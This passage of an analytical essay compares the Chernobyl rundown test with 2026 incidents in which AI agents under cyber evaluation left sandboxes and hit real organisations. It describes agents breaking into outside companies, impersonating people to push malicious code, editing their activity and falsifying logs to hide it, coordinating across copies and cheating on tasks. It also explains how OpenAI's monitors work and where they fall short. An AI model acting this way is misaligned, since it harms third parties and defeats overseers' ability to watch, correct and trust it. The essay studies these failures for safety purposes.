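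Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one of the companies shared its name with the fictional company in the test. Anthropic's worst incident also began with a shared company name in Irregular's environment, so the two models may have had the same task.

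Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realised it had reached real companies, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

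This is a generous description of three break-ins. It was better for Gemini to stop inside another company's system than to carry on, but no check had kept it out. The claim also rests on Google's word, since Google has released no records of the runs. Google did tell the three companies. If it learned of the problem only when Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July, it could hardly have warned other developers in May. But it then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI published their own cases.

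Irregular told ETV Bharat that the same problem caused the other companies' incidents and that it had fixed all the known faults. Because one contractor's faults produced the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, they aren't three independent signs of how often evaluations go wrong. They are better evidence that three large companies didn't check that a contractor's test environment was isolated before running unfiltered models in it.

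Press reports sometimes list OpenAI among the Irregular clients that had such incidents. But the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself, and the reports describe no OpenAI incident at Irregular. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as saying that the incidents show the need for rigorous testing and promising a white paper. ETV Bharat also mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September, but gives no details.

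### Internet access by design

In the AISI case, the agents had internet access by design, and there was no misconfigured connection or escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. They gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download the tools a human attacker would have, and they switched off the developers' filters. AISI wrote that both choices were common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

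Agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent other people messages and files to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

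The behaviour was concentrated in one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have so small a share of the ten runs by chance only about one time in 60. They were not quite independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the true gap between the models may be smaller. The figures also come from a single task, and AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour would be in other settings.

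Several of the causes were also present in the Hugging Face case. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI found that some agents did the same when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

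AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had published its own study of cheating on 21 July, the same day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and both were reasons to reconsider. The first of the unsanctioned actions came four days later.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. They responded far faster than OpenAI did, although some of the activity was already up to three days old. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself.

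AISI found no real-world harm, largely because people outside the institute were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that several cases came close to causing harm. In the GPT-4 tests of 2023, a researcher relayed every message between the model and one unsuspecting worker. In July 2026 the agents wrote to strangers directly, and nobody at AISI read the messages before they were sent.

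### Stopping and restarting

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made their return conditional on three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the pause began, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, and could resume most of its testing. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation; they used to grant it by default in this kind of test. Before setting a task, they also check that it can be solved in the intended way, which addresses a cause shared by the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases.

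OpenAI had to stop a second time after a model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration fault on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The company had announced tighter controls a month earlier. It suspended its main training for almost two weeks and restarted it on 1 October, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

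Since then OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. Its agents instead use stored web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI considers this sufficient for training and for most evaluation. It said its safeguards would have to improve before it restored access, but gave no other criteria. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has also turned off live web access in its internal evaluations.

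The isolation is still imperfect. After the July attack, OpenAI kept connections to a few outside services for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had its strongest models attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some also escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI fixed the faults and reported them to the software's makers. These results are a good reason to test a sandbox before relying on it, which AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had not done thoroughly enough before the summer. The next model may also find faults that these models missed.

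### Monitoring while the test runs

Isolation failed or was missing in every case, and none of the organisations monitored its evaluation as it ran. OpenAI announced in August that its safety teams should receive an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. By the autumn it was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring. The first checks the model's internal activity for warning signs, and the second uses other models to review its reasoning and tool use. The third is an investigating agent that reads the whole record and decides whether to call a person.

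When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through this monitor, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the monitor after studying that attack, so the replay is an easy test.

The incident of 20 September was a harder test because nobody had planned it. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had needed nine days to connect the break-in with its own evaluation. One case can't show how often the system misses something, but the system did work on an unfamiliar failure. A responder also acted on the alert, which had not happened in June.

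OpenAI says that the monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but it can only count the attempts it knows about. The layer that reads reasoning has a further weakness, since AISI had found that models often cheat without writing anything that reveals it. The probes of internal activity may help, though OpenAI has released little evidence of how well they work. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, that detection after the event would not be enough. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to alert a person, an agent can take many actions in that time.

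### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before each frontier training run. AISI, which has worked on safety cases since 2024, defines one as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer states its claims, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, and gives the evidence for each.

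By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave. An internal safety group may review the decision to advance a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

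A safety case would have been most useful at Anthropic. The company told its models that they had no internet access, and a written case would have needed evidence for this. A simple check would have shown that the claim was false. A safety case would have helped less at AISI, where the staff knew about the internet connection and thought the risk acceptable. A reviewer might have disagreed, but only after noticing how much the models had improved.

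At OpenAI the answer depends on who wrote the case and when. A case from early June could have listed the agents' isolation as evidence, although one OpenAI team already knew that agents had got around it. A safety case is only as good as the facts its writers have, and the RBMK's had the same weakness in its claim about the loss of cooling water. OpenAI's reviewers work for the company, so outsiders have to trust them to delay a model their colleagues want to train. OpenAI has at least held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

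### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Much of the testing of frontier models still happens inside the companies that make them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In September Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators in its offices with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

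| Organisation | What it will assess | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of the monitors, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
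| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can verify it independently.

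Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from the promise. They have a grievance, but one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such an arrangement works. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

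The terms do protect the assessors in one useful way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The larger gap for the safety of testing is that none of the four agreements covers how OpenAI contains its most dangerous evaluations. METR had asked to study the company's internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but its first assignment is much narrower. The assessment of the monitors would come closest to covering containment, if the two sides agree on it.

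METR is also becoming the usual reviewer for these incidents. It investigated the Hugging Face attack, and both Anthropic and AISI said they wanted it to review their incidents. Having a single nonprofit review all these cases is valuable because it can compare them. However, METR depends on the cooperation of the organisations it reviews, and any blind spot it has will affect every review.

### Few common rules, and the pull towards realism

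OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, without defining what counts as appropriate. OpenAI linked its new assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The code and the accord cover who may examine a model but give little guidance on how to run a hazardous test.

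AISI has gone further on that question. In its sandboxing guidelines, it tells evaluators to fit the sandbox to the design of the test, and on 12 October it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. But AISI already had the guidelines when its own agents attacked strangers, which suggests that guidance is not enough. California's lawsuit may produce a stronger requirement, but it would bind only one company.

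Common rules would also have to settle how realistic a test may be. Research by AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need to give models large computing budgets to see what they can do, which means longer runs. In December OpenAI wrote that tests should become as realistic as possible as models improve, because stronger models notice signs that a test is artificial and adjust their behaviour. But realistic tests also make it harder to recognise when a model has accidentally reached a real company, as the Claude models did.

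Stored web pages are one compromise, though a model that knows the live web may notice that the pages do not change. In September, AISI tried another, a full simulation, to see whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside its task. Mythos 5 had done much the same in July to a real project, whose maintainer turned the code away. Astra attacked such software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But if it recognised the simulation, as OpenAI's December warning implies it might have, its true rate of such attacks could be higher or lower than the test found.

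## Where the reactor test and the AI evaluations are alike, and where they differ

The rundown test and the AI evaluations both had a safety purpose. The engineers at Chernobyl were testing a voltage regulator, but the AI testers were measuring a dangerous ability and had told the models to break into things. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's evaluation "an obviously dangerous situation". Few people would have said that about a test of a generator, so the AI testers had less excuse for overlooking the risk.

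### Protections that the testers switched off

Both groups disabled protections to run their tests, but this had more to do with what went wrong at OpenAI than at Chernobyl. Most of what the Chernobyl crew disabled made no difference to the accident. The one possible exception was the shutdown on low water, a setting that the crew failed to move, though the test did not require them to leave it where it was. OpenAI estimates that its missing monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

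In the first days after OpenAI's announcement, some people took comfort from the missing safeguards. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that this was a training exercise with the guardrails disabled, so it showed roughly the worst that could happen. He did not expect the guardrails to hold forever, though. His point holds for the models' score, which was supposed to be an upper limit, but not for the attack, because the agents reached Hugging Face's real servers without guardrails.

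### Outside known territory

The AI testers resembled the Chernobyl crew more closely in relying on past experience that no longer applied. Doan and Anderson interviewed Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers who built ExploitGym, for *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. His team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had designed a mechanism to detect them, but had not foreseen how far the cheating would go. Until July, models that cheated had always stayed inside the sandbox and the files that came with the task.

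Engineers had likewise run the rundown test three times without damaging a reactor. The fourth time, the core was in a state nobody had analysed, with 8 rods left in reserve and its power split into two peaks. OpenAI's July evaluation was also new in several ways at once. A model built for very long tasks was working on problems it could not solve, and hundreds of copies of it were in contact with one another.

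INSAG's remedy for unknown conditions was to stop and analyse them. This is possible in principle for a reactor, although later models of the accident gave very different sizes for the surge. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's internal numbers what it will do over a week of work. An AI developer can only move into unknown conditions in stages, with short runs before long ones, a few agents before thousands, and someone reading the records at each stage. OpenAI instead resumed with tens of thousands of agents three days after one of them had caused an outage.

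### Barriers that failed together

The closest likeness is between the shutdown rods and the sandboxes. Both were the last protection, and their numbers made them look more reliable than they were. Unit 4 had 211 rods, and if their failures had been independent, it would have been practically impossible for most of them to fail at once. But most had the same graphite displacer with the same column of water beneath it, so they added reactivity at the same moment. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes depended on one shared service. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more rods or sandboxes of the same kind does not prevent it.

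The reactor's control rods failed and probably also set off the explosion, while OpenAI's sandboxes only failed to fully contain the agents. But the shared service that was part of the sandboxes' isolation also gave the agents a place to find one another, so the containment contributed something to the attack.

The crew at Chernobyl had better grounds for trusting the emergency shutdown than OpenAI's staff had for trusting the isolation. The crew's instructions gave no hint that the shutdown depended on the margin, whereas OpenAI's staff had already seen agents get past the isolation. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, security specialists also thought the arrangement was weak in principle. Martin Boone, a security researcher, said such an environment should have no physical connection to the internet, and Jake Williams said a model able to do what Hugging Face described was never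 fully isolated. They were judging with hindsight, but OpenAI itself concluded in November, in its account of how it manages risk, that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### Warnings, and the decision to stop

At Chernobyl, the warnings about the rods stayed with the institutes and never reached the crew's instructions, whereas at OpenAI they reached people who could have stopped the test but let it continue. OpenAI's staff failed to understand the warnings more than they failed to communicate them, which is closer to the mistake RBMK operators made when they dismissed alarms as false after earlier shutdowns.

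The other companies had also had warnings. In May 2026 METR published a report, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on risks from the AI agents that companies use internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These included escapes from sandboxes, attempts to hide what an agent had done, and less serious incidents such as faked results. All four companies later disclosed or confirmed that a model had entered an outside company's systems, and Google's case happened in the same month as the report.

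That is still better than the Soviet practice, under which the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident of 1975. But the companies shared their incidents voluntarily. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants reporting to be mandatory, told The Indian Express in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not know for sure.

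Neither the Chernobyl programme nor OpenAI's evaluation had a rule for when to stop. The omission was worse in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, because stopping was safe. By 01:23 on 26 April, the Chernobyl crew could not shut down their reactor without destroying it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert and lost only some data and time. Stopping will remain that easy only while a model runs on its developer's own computers, because a model that had copied itself elsewhere would keep running.

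The agents also had no good way to stop. OpenAI listed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the headings in its explanation of the incident. An agent with an impossible task could fail it or look for a workaround, and the company had trained the model to persist. The Chernobyl crew were in a somewhat similar position when they could not reach 700 MW and settled for 200. Testers could give an agent a way to report that a task can't be done, and score an accurate report as a success. That would probably remove some of the pressure to break rules, though AISI found that some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed.

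### Opponents and accidents

A reactor has no goal, and unit 4 reached the gap in its protection through a series of human decisions and physical effects. An AI agent with a goal can search for a gap. If each of 1,200 agents independently has one chance in 1,000 of finding a hole in its sandbox, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. If the agents can exchange messages, they can all then use the hole, whereas an accident at one RBMK reactor did not make an accident at another more likely.

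People disagree about how far the agents can be said to have had goals. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the model did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell", according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The attack surprised people partly because the agents had apparently chosen Hugging Face as a target independently. Marcus thought the system had set itself no high-level goal and was "just trying to cheat on a test".

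Marcus wrote before METR's report came out, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with his description. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" and then seems to have agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. But OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, so the behaviour may be a habit of cooperation carried too far. Either way, the people who design the sandbox have to plan for an opponent.

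An opponent can also interfere with the evidence. The instruments at Chernobyl were slow and incomplete, but nothing in the reactor falsified their readings, whereas the OpenAI agents had falsified some of their logs. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the outside investigators, told The Indian Express that the investigators' AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also said they were not confident they would have noticed if the model doing the analysis had lied to them.

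### The size of the harm, and the chance to learn

The Chernobyl explosion killed about 30 people within a few months and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. After the AI incidents of 2026, several companies had to rebuild some servers and change passwords. The reactor accident was so much worse that the two are hardly comparable in outcome.

The harm that each could have caused is harder to compare. A reactor's worst accident is limited by the fuel it contains and, to some extent, by where it stands. An agent on the internet has no fixed limit, since the harm depends on what it reaches and what it is trying to do. The harm in July stayed small only because of the agents' aims, and Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

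AI developers have a large advantage over the Chernobyl investigators because they can run the same model many times and change one condition at a time. Nobody could run unit 4 again after April 1986, and INSAG still could not say for certain what had started the runaway. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run such tests too, with access to the models involved and their training data. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI has "deactivated permanently" its research model. If that means nobody can run it, the company has given up the best way of studying the model that most needs study. Keeping the model is also risky, because anyone who steals a copy has it for good.

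Like the tests at Chernobyl, AI evaluations before release can reveal a fault while there is still time to fix it. Engineers found the flaw in the rods during unit 4's start-up, but the plant put the reactor into service anyway. Early discovery only helps if somebody then holds the product back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when OpenAI announced that the model had taken part in the attack.

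### The set-up or the model

People disagreed in 2026 about who was at fault, much as they had after Chernobyl. The security specialists mostly blamed the people who ran the test. Williams called it a huge control failure by OpenAI, and the consultant Daniel Card said the company had put too little effort into isolating the environment. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026), an opinion piece, took the same side, with the summary "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Their position resembles that of the Soviet delegation in Vienna, which blamed the crew.

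Mowshowitz accepts that infrastructure and supervision also failed, but he thinks the failure of alignment training, which is supposed to give a model acceptable aims, matters most. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies what agents can do and why, also thinks the problem has deeper causes. He pointed to OpenAI's finding that its agents had cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, one involving a protein database and another a spreadsheet. Nobody had told those agents to attack anything. Volkov and Dyatlov made a similar case against the reactor's design.

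Unlike those who argued over Chernobyl in 1986, people can partly test these claims by comparing cases where only the set-up or only the machine differs.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl: the reactivity margin, from 30 rods to 7 | The faulty rods | At 30 the shutdown works from the start; at 7 it adds reactivity for eight seconds |
| Chernobyl: the rods and the void coefficient | The state of the core | Computer models show a quick shutdown instead of a surge |
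| AISI: the AI model | The test environment, with small variations | Unsanctioned actions in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of 44 runs by five other models |
| OpenAI: the standard instructions and software | The AI models | Attacks on out-of-scope systems fall more than a hundredfold, on OpenAI's estimate |

In both the reactor test and the AI evaluations, changing either the set-up or the thing being tested greatly reduces the danger, so neither cause is secondary. AISI's result counts against blaming only the set-up, because seven models had nearly the same set-up and one of them accounted for most of the trouble. OpenAI's estimate counts equally against blaming only the model.

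The expected number of breaches is roughly the number of runs, multiplied by the share in which the agent tries to get out and the share of those attempts that succeed. If agents tried to get out in 8 per cent of 30,000 runs, the lowest rate of cheating that AISI measured, they would make 2,400 attempts, and the sandbox would have to stop all but one in 2,400 to keep the expected number of breaches at one. If better instructions cut the attempts a hundredfold, to 24, the sandbox could be much weaker. This calculation overstates the danger in one way, because most cheating never leaves the sandbox, but understates it in another, because the attempts are not independent and agents can share a method once it has worked.

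In an August comment on OpenAI's timeline, Willison (2026) suspected that the key was that the trouble arose while OpenAI was training a model. The attack came from an evaluation, but OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded exploiting the surroundings. Those rewards are the closest equivalent in 2026 to the reactor's control rods, because in both cases the makers built in a fault without meaning to.

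Developers' interests shaped both disputes. In 2026 Anthropic and Meta mainly blamed the test set-up, much as the reactor's developers had blamed its operators. Developers have reason to prefer such explanations, because repairing a test set-up removes the fault, while a fault in a model may affect every product that uses it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That conclusion is more believable because it went against OpenAI's interest, and Volkov's letter is believable for the same reason.

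Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), computer scientists who have argued for some time against treating AI as an exceptional danger, look for a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem but think the alignment failure holds lessons too, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. That would settle much of the dispute in OpenAI's case, since one company trained the models and ran the test. It would settle less where a contractor built the environment, because a court would still have to divide the blame. The Soviet court did not do this after Chernobyl, since it tried the plant's staff and none of the designers.

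### Is it more dangerous not to test?

A serious objection to running fewer dangerous tests is that if developers stop testing, they will still build and release models, and nobody will know what those models can do. Defenders of the GPT-4 tests argued this in 2023. He, whose own benchmark was the one that went wrong, asked for stricter evaluations and more secure software to run them, but did not ask developers to stop using the benchmark.

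Chernobyl partly supports this objection. The plant should have tested the rundown before unit 4 entered service, when the fuel would have been fresh and the fixed absorbers still in the core. Losing water would then have added much less reactivity, so the delay made the test more dangerous. AI developers have a similar reason to test early, while a model is too weak for a mistake to do much harm.

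But the objection compares testing with no testing, and the decisions that mattered in 2026 were smaller. OpenAI had to decide whether to add a monitor, and AISI whether to allow live internet access. For each protection that testers remove, the useful question is whether its absence teaches them enough to justify the extra risk. This is the inequality for the GPT-4 tests, applied to one protection at a time. With p still the chance that the release causes serious harm, and Δq the extra share of that harm that the test would prevent, the added risk Δr has to satisfy

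Δr < Δq·p

Suppose p is 1 in 100 and live internet access raises the share from 50 to 55 per cent. The access is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 2,000 to the risk of the test. For OpenAI's missing monitor, Δq was about zero, so no added risk was worth accepting. Switching off the filters is easier to defend because Δq was large.

The objection also assumes that the model will exist and that people will use it. OpenAI did not intend to release its research model, so it could have accepted some delay and waited for better monitoring. Marcus concluded more broadly that developers should slow down. Pausing only the testing would be the worst way to do this, since models released in the meantime would go untested. OpenAI's pause in September avoided this problem because it stopped training as well.

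### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They described it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and said this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. On this view, engineers can manage the risks of AI as they manage other risks, by identifying particular dangers and defending against each.

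The repair of the RBMKs is a good example of what they have in mind. Engineers added absorbers, rebuilt the rods and raised the margin, and the reactors went on producing electricity. The repair also shows the risk of relying on such practice, because the design institute had proposed a limit on withdrawn rods in 1984, but nobody put it into force until after the 1986 explosion.

By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded something similar. They wrote that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, as opposed to releasing them. They now want more research on controlling agents, usable tools based on that research, and changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. They also say that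 controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem, which fits a little awkwardly with their claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs.

They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, and think the incidents support it. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, so society had time to respond. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, interpreted the events very differently. In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, she wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

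Cotra's percentage is an impression, and she gave no scale for checking it. The continuity hypothesis is easier to test, and Chernobyl is a useful case because small warnings did come before the disaster. The Leningrad accident happened more than ten years earlier, and the rods were measured more than two years earlier. This continuous run of warnings gave the Soviet authorities time to act, but they did not use it. OpenAI and AISI have responded much faster, adding new isolation and monitoring within a few months, which favours Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

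However, the RBMK stayed the same between warnings, so a repair that worked in 1984 would have worked in 1986. AI models change every few months, and a sandbox that contains one may not contain its successor. The hypothesis also depends on agents remaining bad at hiding. If they get better at it, warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about what would have prevented the attack in July, but their confidence about later models is much less well supported.

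Ordinary safety practice also includes inspectors and licences, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is far more worried about AI than Kapoor and Narayanan are, complained to The Indian Express that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, so they and Kokotajlo are close on this point. The Soviet Union had a nuclear regulator and written safety rules in 1986, but the RBMK's design breached nine articles of those rules.
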